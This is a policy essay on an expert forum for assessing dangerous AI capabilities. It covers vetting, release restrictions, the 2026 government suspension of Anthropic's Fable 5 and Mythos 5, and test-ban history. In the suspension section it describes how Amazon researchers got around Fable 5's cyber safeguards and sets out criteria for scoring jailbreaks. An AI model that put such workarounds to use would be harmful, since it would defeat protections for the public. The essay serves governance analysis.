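**Abilities** are closer to the danger, and a rule that names one also applies to models nobody has built yet. But someone has to test for them, and the rule must be worded precisely enough for two companies to reach the same result. The most precise wording may reveal a bottleneck, so a forum could publish a general description, as Pannu and colleagues do, and give the exact test only to developers and approved testers.

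A rule based on use separates the vaccine researcher from the attacker, which is what most people want a rule to do. The 2017 Wassenaar exemption, for example, depends on why someone shares the technology. But an AI company often sees only a question, and people can lie about their reasons, so this kind of rule works better for an organization that can document a project than for an anonymous customer.

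Companies have begun to write rules about users. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet people who want access to advanced capabilities. To get GPT-Rosalind-6, an organization must show that it has a legitimate life sciences mission, a credible use for the model and control over who can log in. Qualified staff must review the model's output before it influences an experiment. Google DeepMind may also skip its usual assessment of dangerous abilities for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

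Vetting cannot exclude everyone dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before prosecutors could charge him. He would have passed almost any check on his employer and purpose. Vetting may also shut out capable scientists at small or poorly funded institutions, particularly outside the countries where the companies are based. It therefore seems unwise to skip the tests just because the users are trusted.

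The best entry on an AI list would probably name an ability and the users and uses that remain acceptable, with models listed only as examples that have shown the ability. A hypothetical entry might cover any model that at least doubles the share of beginners who complete a specific laboratory task, compared with using the internet alone. The developer could offer that help to vetted laboratories for documented projects but would have to block it for everyone else. People who test models or screen DNA orders would be explicitly exempt. The entry would lapse after a year unless the experts renewed it, so someone would have to check whether the task was still a bottleneck.

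## Who acts on a finding, and how fast

A forum's finding has no effect until someone acts on it. That would usually be the developer, which can change or withhold its own model, but governments can act too. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models three days after their launch, although no forum had advised the government and no settled procedure existed.

### Responses in order of force

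The mildest response is for experts to advise the developer privately. The company alone decides what to do and can act within hours, for example by adding a filter. The experts say which answers are worth filtering, as the NNSA did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Private advice takes little effort and is easy to reverse, but if the company ignores it, nobody outside will know.

The developer usually decides whether to warn defenders, because it controls the details of the finding. It would mainly warn companies that can patch their software after a cyber finding, but after a biological one it might need to reach DNA suppliers, vaccine developers and public health laboratories, and may not know whom to contact. A forum could tell it, and could also judge how much to reveal, since the warning is itself an information hazard.

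A developer can also restrict the release to chosen users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at cyberattacks to release publicly. It gave the model to selected partners in government and technology through Project Glasswing. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the participating companies maintain critical infrastructure and were supposed to use the model to find and patch security holes. Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start before attackers got something comparable.

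Rosen and Covino support this approach but say it gives defenders an advantage only if information about the security holes reaches everyone who has to patch them. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar cyber abilities already. The head start may therefore have been short.

Choosing the partners was a security decision. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat. A forum's security experts could have checked the list of partners beforehand. Its biologists would also have to say how long a restriction should last. Two months is enough to patch a lot of software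 but not to develop a vaccine, so some biological abilities might have to stay restricted for years.

A delay hurts a company more, because it gives up part of its lead over competitors. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. The company decides whether to delay, but a forum could help by saying what the delay should achieve, such as a test the model must pass or a defense that must be ready. Without such a goal, outsiders can't tell whether six weeks is too long or too short.

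Only a government can compel a company to withdraw a model. A forum could give officials evidence and a second opinion, but an agency would have to issue the order and defend it in court.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

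| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have got around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
| June 12, about 5:20 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick bars foreign nationals from using either model without a license |
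| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets a list of named organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again |

The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out all users. A US official says in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that when Amodei phoned to say the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

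Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. President Trump's June 2 executive order did not authorize mandatory licenses, but the government used an older law to get much the same result.

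Government officials say that Anthropic knew people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and did not take the problem seriously. Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export control order when he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials described the controls to Politico as a last resort after hours of discussion.

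Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he said that CAISI handles assessments (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

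Anthropic says that it had explicit government approval to release Fable 5, and that testers, including some from the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the release. It says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. A source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to fix anything.

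Anthropic describes the workaround as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic then tried at least eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration.

Outside specialists mostly support Anthropic on this technical point. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any normal defender would ask. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue. But officials may have had information that these experts lacked. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the workaround, though it was unclear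 what evidence the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." But the US official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes not good enough. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, so outsiders have only these two summaries of its findings.

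### Would a routine have prevented it?

Hersman blames the "pickup game" of June on the lack of standard processes, along with complicated law and obstacles to sharing information. There is good evidence that a procedure was missing. The government had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justified action, and Anthropic had none for which ones to fix first. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

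- How far does it take the user beyond what other available tools can do?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else find it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question and fairly low on the second. It would probably score high on the other two, because asking a model to fix code takes no special skill. The June proposal did not say how to combine the scores, so two people could have disagreed about whether the finding was serious. But independent testers could have answered the first question by giving the same prompts to older models, probably within a day.

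A forum could have agreed on the questions and lined up the testers before the launch. It could also have settled whom an outside company should tell about a flaw, what evidence the developer gets to see, and which temporary measures to try before a shutdown. Rosen and Covino propose a similar council inside government that would convene vetted outside experts once an incident passed a set severity. They would also tie warning signs to responses chosen in advance, such as stronger export controls.

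A forum would have to rewrite the third question for biology. Anthropic measures effort mostly by how much skilled prompting and how many retries a jailbreak needs. That effort may be most of the work in a cyberattack, but it is only a small part of making a biological weapon.

Other facts count against Hersman's explanation. After nearly two years of joint testing, Anthropic and the government had a routine for the period before launch, but none for a flaw found afterward. They also distrusted each other. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. By June, one administration official was telling Axios, "They screwed us," and a person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be a change of attitude. A procedure agreed among experts would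 not have bound an official who thought the company was acting in bad faith. Better technical advice about checking nationality would not have helped either if Lutnick wanted the models offline.

That month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, and the company released the model more widely in July. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable. OpenAI had no more of a procedure to rely on than Anthropic did, but it avoided a shutdown, perhaps because it had not yet launched the model, and holding a model back is easier than recalling one. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Hersman seems right that the lack of a procedure led to improvisation, but that doesn't fully explain why Anthropic's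 case ended in a worldwide shutdown.

Whatever a forum had agreed, experts without clearances could not have assessed intelligence about a Chinese group, a gap that Hersman's proposed fusion center would fill. They also could not have decided how much risk the country should accept to give defenders a better tool.

### The funding pause of 2014–17

The closest precedent in biology, a US pause on research funding, took much longer to end. In summer 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled anthrax samples that colleagues wrongly believed were dead, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On October 17 the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better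 at spreading through the air among mammals. The government also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them resume.

In May 2016, the biosecurity board that had reviewed the bird-flu papers delivered its recommendations for what should replace the pause, after a contractor had produced a risk analysis of more than 1,000 pages. The government took another 19 months to turn the advice into a review process for risky grants, and lifted the pause on December 19, 2017.

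The pause lasted about 38 months, while the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The difference is mostly due to what had to happen before each could end. Anthropic had to fix one flaw to the satisfaction of a few agencies, and it had paying customers waiting. In 2014 the government wanted a general policy for a whole field, and the waiting scientists had much less influence.

A forum could shorten the first half of such a pause, because it would already have experts and perhaps much of the risk analysis. It could do little about the second half, when officials had the advice and were deciding what to do with it. A pause of 38 months would outlast several generations of AI models, so any recommendation to hold back a model should state the condition for releasing it in terms that a tester can check.

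The government could pause the virus research without a new law because it funded the research. For the same reason, the pause did not apply to privately funded laboratories. Frontier developers don't depend on federal grants, so the government needs another legal power to stop them. In June it used one designed for exports.

### Advice or the power to block

An advisory forum has little power to penalize developers, which makes it easier for them to talk openly but also lets them ignore its advice. A forum that could block a release would be harder to ignore, but developers would have a reason to withhold their worst findings from it.

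This tradeoff depends partly on how likely a hidden finding is to come out. Let *B* be the cost to the company of a blocked release, and *r* the chance that reporting a finding leads to a block. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders discover a finding the company has hidden, in which case they block the release and add a penalty, *P*. Reporting has the lower expected cost when

*r × B < q × (B + P)*

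Suppose half of all reports lead to a block and outsiders discover one in five hidden findings. Reporting is then better for the company only if the penalty for hiding a finding exceeds 1.5 times the cost of the block. If outsiders discover three in five, reporting is better even with no penalty. With an advisory forum, the company loses almost nothing by reporting, whatever the chance of discovery, but it also loses little by ignoring the advice.

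The June order probably made companies more afraid of a block. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime." But it was Amazon that reported the flaw in Fable 5, so a problem can come out even if a company stays silent about it.

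The legislation Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would change several parts of this calculation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* sets out the proposal's five principles. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

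The embedded evaluators matter most for a forum because they would make findings harder to hide. Mandatory testing would keep companies from avoiding reports by not looking for dangers. A power to block seems much safer with both measures in place.

Outside checks on AI companies may be weaker in practice than on paper. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that audits and risk reports will do much to constrain a company that wants to game them. Representative Greg Casar thinks the whole approach is too mild and has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

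Sacks objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the many businesses making small custom models cannot. When Sacks made a similar charge in August, Amodei replied that whether regulation helps big companies depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier developers, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

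Sacks is right about fixed costs, since a team of resident evaluators would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a firm of twenty people. However, exempting all small models would leave out some dangerous ones, because people can download and modify them until few protections remain. A forum could avoid most of the problem by tying duties to abilities that experts have judged dangerous. A company making a custom model for sorting invoices would then have no duties.

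Capture could also happen inside the forum. If developers had seats on a body that could block releases, they would be voting on their competitors' products. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. There is no evidence that it reported Fable 5 for commercial reasons, but if the forum's decisions were binding, people would suspect such motives whenever a developer reported a competitor's model.

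One compromise is to require testing without giving the testers a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff. On its present budget, the center could easily fall behind if several companies launched models in the same month.

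The forum should probably remain advisory, with a government agency holding the power to block under a specific law. US drug regulation works roughly this way, with panels of outside experts advising the Food and Drug Administration, which makes the decision. Even while objecting to the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. The law could let the agency act alone in an emergency for up to two weeks, after which it would need a published opinion from the forum to continue. Under that rule, the controls on Fable 5 would have expired on June 26 unless the experts had found a reason to keep them.

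## Membership, money and cooperation between rival states

A forum that can only advise depends on people trusting its advice. Developers may distrust a panel appointed by governments, and almost everyone else may distrust one that developers fund. Trust is even harder to establish between countries. American and Chinese companies both build powerful models, but neither government is likely to tell the other's experts what it knows about weapons.

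### Who pays and who appoints

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum fund it, and their representatives govern it. A member that dislikes the group's conclusions can withhold both money and information.

The British government is trying both public and company support. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, published on October 24, 2026, announces £100 million for the new lab from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company, will collaborate with the lab.

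The lab is only a partial example for a forum, because its stated task is defense and detection. It will start by using AI to spot new biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Its announced tasks do not include judging whether a company's model is too dangerous to release, so its work is unlikely to show whether companies would keep supporting a body that reached unwelcome conclusions about them.

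The companies are contributing credits, model access and technical help rather than cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only with the company that issued them. If the pledges come through in full, the lab will depend on two suppliers for two thirds of its resources. That may be fine for vaccine research, but a forum funded this way would be judging companies that could cripple its work by not renewing their credits.

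A forum has to accept some help from companies, since only the developer can give testers an unreleased model. It would depend less on developers' goodwill if a law or a long contract required them to provide access and computing time regardless of the forum's last verdict.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit, with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. The government has not said who will choose the committee. Stan notes that the announcement also doesn't specify a director, a site, a start date or how many years the £100 million has to last.

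A US government advisory board depends much less on companies but heavily on its host agency, which usually pays its costs, picks its members and writes the questions it considers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires balanced membership and mostly open meetings, with an exception for secrets. Federal conflict-of-interest rules apply to members who serve as individual experts but generally not to those who represent an industry, because their loyalties are supposed to be obvious.

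| Body | Who pays | Who chooses its people | Who could most easily put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Any large member |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | The government, plus credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic | Not yet announced | The government and the two companies |
| US advisory board | The host agency | The host agency | The head of the agency, or a new president |

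### Handling conflicts of interest

An expert has a conflict of interest when they are supposed to judge impartially but would benefit from a particular conclusion. Even an honest expert who has worked happily with a company for years may give it the benefit of the doubt. But so many specialists have ties to developers that a forum excluding all of them might have hardly anyone left.

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Members list their employers, grants and shares so readers can discount their advice accordingly. But disclosure doesn't change the advice, and it helps little if nearly every member has similar ties.

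**Recusal** means that a member stays out of a decision they have a stake in. On many panels, members step aside only when their own company's product comes up. That rule would be too weak for AI, because someone who owns OpenAI shares might also gain if the forum held back an Anthropic model. Developers' employees should probably take no part in the verdict on any frontier model. They could answer the experts' questions and leave before anyone gives an estimate. A virologist who once had a small grant from a developer could disclose it and stay.

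Philanthropists can provide outside funding, but they may have financial stakes in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest donors to work on AI safety and biosecurity, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A levy on developers might be safer if a legislature set the amount for several years at a time. The reporting office that O'Brien and colleagues designed would cost about $8 million a year, or roughly $1.3 million each if six developers shared it. US drug companies already pay fees toward the review of their products under a similar system. Critics say the fees make the regulator too eager to please the industry, but no single company can cut its payments after the regulator refuses to approve its drug.

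Finally, a forum can leave the testing to **evaluators with no stake in the result**. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would use government-funded research centers, whose contracts restrict outside work, so a developer can't reward them with future business. It is based on a federal program in which independent assessors check the security of cloud services and a government official makes the final decision. The proposal would be stricter than that program, because the Defense Department would pay the centers, while cloud companies generally hire their own assessors. However, the centers would not be independent of the government, because the National Security Agency, whose standard they would apply, is also part of the Defense Department.

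The choice of members can bias a forum even if no member has a conflict of interest to disclose. The same proposal cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency set up in 2021 without publishing criteria for joining. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and the agency's own advisers later told it to explain how others could join. A forum could avoid this complaint by publishing a list of the expertise it needs and inviting applications.

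### A board that lasted ten months

The Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024, on President Biden's orders. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as academics, civil rights leaders and public officials. They advised on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Infrastructure is a different subject from weapons, but few other government bodies have given permanent seats to the heads of so many leading developers.

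On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. According to Reuters, the dismissal letter described the move as eliminating "the misuse of resources" and putting national security first. A spokesperson said the department would no longer tolerate committees whose agendas undermined its mission or the president's, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the AI board and seven other bodies as of March 7.

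The notice contains no criticism of the board's work. The board ended in a general dismissal of advisers, so better advice would probably not have saved it. The January dismissals included the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating Chinese hackers' break-ins at US telephone companies. In a letter released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but objected that no qualified replacements were ready.

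The March notice also ended a council whose legal status had let companies and agencies discuss threats in private since 2006. A forum can therefore lose its legal protection even if all its members want it to continue.

The eight bodies were "discretionary," which meant the department could close them without asking Congress. A law could make a forum harder to abolish, although a hostile government could still leave its seats empty or cut its budget. A forum based outside government, with several years' funding in advance and staggered terms for its members, would be more likely to survive an election. It could also keep copies of its unclassified records in a second country. But it would still need the government's cooperation for classified testing, which no charter can guarantee.

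### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Rival states have sometimes sent scientists to work out technical facts together before their diplomats negotiated. In 1958, when the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests, President Eisenhower first wanted experts to work out how to detect cheating. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political question that experts could not settle, but he gave way in May. Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21.

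The scientists agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Deep underground explosions were harder, because the only sign might be a tremor that looked like an earthquake. Their main way to distinguish the two was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. But they had records from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a small American test called Rainier.

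*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the two sides bargained over the monitoring network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying most explosions down to one kiloton would take about 650. Both delegations accepted a plan based on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships. Its designer expected it to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10%, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts declared such a system feasible but did not settle who could order an inspection.

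Treaty negotiations began on October 31. That same month, the United States exploded several more bombs underground in a series called Hardtack II, and American scientists concluded from the new records that they had been too optimistic about identifying underground explosions. In January 1959 US diplomats told the Soviets that the agreed network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. The Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

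The new figures were also uncertain. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American scientists, warned officials that further tests might raise or lower the estimates. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, nevertheless told Parliament that month that the new information cast doubt on the system, according to Hansard (1959), the official record of debates.

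The scientists met again late in 1959 to examine the new data, and disagreed about almost all of it. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that every scientist's position matched their nationality. They argued over which instruments to trust and which readings to leave out. Each side then fitted its own line to the magnitudes of the tremors, where *Y* is the size of the explosion in kilotons:

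*American scientists: magnitude = 3.65 + log Y*

*Soviet scientists: magnitude = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y*

The two lines give nearly the same magnitude for a 20-kiloton explosion, 4.95 and 5.07, but for one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this difference greatly changed the estimate of how many natural tremors monitors would have to rule out. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year and the Soviets 3,000.

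Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, and thinks the Americans were genuinely worried about detection. Even Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban in the American group, presented a theory that made a ban look harder to enforce. According to the theory, a cheater who exploded a bomb in a large cavity might weaken the tremor by a factor of up to 300. The evidence was thin enough that honest scientists on each side could reach the conclusion that suited their government.

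The Americans greatly overestimated how many earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that looked like five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales say it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero. Part of the error came from applying results from Nevada to places with different rock. A tremor of magnitude 4.75 meant an explosion of about ten kilotons in Nevada, but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site.

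The correction came too late to affect the first treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground explosions partly because governments believed they could not monitor them. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

A forum on AI could make the same mistake if American and Chinese experts based a threshold on a single trial with beginners. If a second trial gave a different result, each side could defend whichever result suited its own companies. That would be harder if the experts had specified in the original agreement which new results would change the threshold and how they would analyze them.

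### Shared trials before a treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts produced its evidence jointly and had much longer to do it. A disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in July 1976, after Sweden proposed it, to design a worldwide seismic system for detecting nuclear tests. Its members, mostly seismologists, met for four weeks a year until 1996, when states concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

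Its former chairman, Ola Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, describes three large trials:

| Start | Who took part | What they tried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Sending measurements to data centers in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | A similar number | Digital recordings, direct links between computers and a fourth center in Canberra |
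| 1995 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Nearly the full system, with a single data center in Washington |

The participants mostly analyzed natural earthquakes, so no country had to reveal anything about its weapons. If two centers located the same earthquake in different places, the seismologists could look for the error and try again without having to decide whether anyone had cheated or whether a treaty was wise.

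The group's technical influence is easy to trace. By 1978 it had settled on a network of more than 50 stations, and the treaty's monitoring system has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Its political influence is less certain. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits it with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. But states concluded the treaty only after the Cold War ended, and it still has not entered into force.

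Dahlman thinks the formal link to the disarmament conference helped because it encouraged governments to pay for stations as well as send experts. He also credits the group's long mandate and its having only two chairmen in 20 years. BASIC (2013), a British think tank, is more wary of official involvement. It found that groups of government experts had tended toward the "lowest common denominator" and that close government attention could make them less productive. The seismologists may have avoided this because their job was to build a system, not to agree on a policy statement.

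AI developers and weapons experts could run a similar trial on a model that anyone can download. Suppose testing teams in the United States, Britain and China give the model the same harmless laboratory-planning tasks, and report scores of 52%, 54% and 71%. The first two scores may differ by chance. The third is probably higher because that team gave the model better tools or counted refusals differently. The teams could find the cause without sharing anything about their own countries' models, and later results from each country would be easier to compare. The first seismic trial took eight years to arrange, but this one might take a few months.

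In such a trial, a model's performance on a harmless task may be a poor guide to its performance on a dangerous one. The seismic trials did not have this weakness, because the same instruments record tremors from both earthquakes and explosions. The trial would also show only whether the teams could measure an ability, not whether they would honestly report what they found in an unreleased model.

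### What Pugwash achieved

The Pugwash Conferences, which the Asilomar organizers take as their model, brought scientists together without a government mandate. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell and first met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. Participants came as individuals, so they could try out ideas that their governments had not approved.

Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says that the Pugwash conferences helped achieve the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, limits on missile defenses, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, but he does not show how. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders, though the prize doesn't show what would have happened without them. Their influence is hard to prove because the discussions were private and some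 participants also advised their governments directly.

In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations to monitor a test ban with fewer foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the suggestion in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the 1963 treaty didn't cover underground tests, so the stations weren't needed. The episode shows that an idea from scientists' private talks could reach a head of government within months, but it is far from showing that Pugwash produced the treaty.

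The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, are AI's version of Pugwash. Participants include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. Gardels reports that the group called for red lines, including one against AI systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction, and for early-warning thresholds below those lines. Its best-known participants are computer scientists, so the group would need weapons experts to say where the thresholds should be.

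### Groups that already cross borders

More than 40 people, from several of the communities a standing forum would need, signed the NTI statement associated with the AIxBio Global Forum. They include Yao and other scientists at Chinese institutions, an Anthropic employee, and David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's bird-flu paper in 2012. None lists a Russian affiliation. They agree that AI could help less skilled attackers and make the worst attacks more severe. The statement shows that the two sides can agree on the general danger, but because it sets no threshold, it doesn't show that they would agree about a particular model.

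A smaller working group, on AI and biology, has gone into more detail. It is part of a dialogue on military AI that includes Chinese and Russian experts and is run by INHR, a nonprofit with an office in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* says the group first met in May 2024 and met again in 2025 in Geneva, in Shanghai and online, with everyone taking part as an individual.

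The group made 20 recommendations, including three that would be useful starting points for a forum. It recommended that each government name one institution as its technical contact for other governments, that governments share information about threats, and that testers use safe substitutes when confirming that a model has an ability would require making something dangerous. The last two can be followed while keeping the most sensitive details secret.

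Fifteen organizations endorsed the recommendations, including Tianjin University's biosafety center, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. No frontier developer endorsed them, and CNAS has a policy of not endorsing such documents. No Russian organization endorsed them either, so the document is better evidence of agreement between Chinese and Western biosecurity specialists than of cooperation with Russia.

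The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons, has come closer to an official forum of this kind. Its temporary working group on AI had 15 members, including one from Google DeepMind, one from a Chinese government research academy and an Austrian army specialist in defense against CBRN weapons. None came from Russia. The European Union and the United States paid for the group's work, and China hosted one of its three full meetings, in Shanghai. The OPCW published the result, *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026.

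That report finds that AI tools for planning chemical synthesis could reduce the expertise and time needed to make toxic chemicals. Its 16 recommendations include building partnerships between AI developers, chemists and arms control experts, and listing warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions on synthesis platforms. Many of the others concern how the organization could use AI in its inspections and training. The group's terms of reference did not include testing unreleased models, and its mandate ended after a year. Its members concluded that no single assessment could remain sufficient while AI was changing so fast, which is a good argument for a permanent body.

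The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent scientific advisory body. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of scientific academies, simulated one at a meeting in Trieste and chose AI as the test topic. The participants discussed AI's risks and opportunities but did not try to write recommendations, so the exercise did not show whether such a body could agree on any.

### Open to everyone or able to keep secrets

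The more countries a forum admits, the less its members can safely tell each other. An expert who explained which bottleneck in building a weapon a new model removes would be informing every government represented, including any that wanted such a weapon. The law also limits what nuclear experts can share. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and American experts must also follow the rules on Restricted Data.

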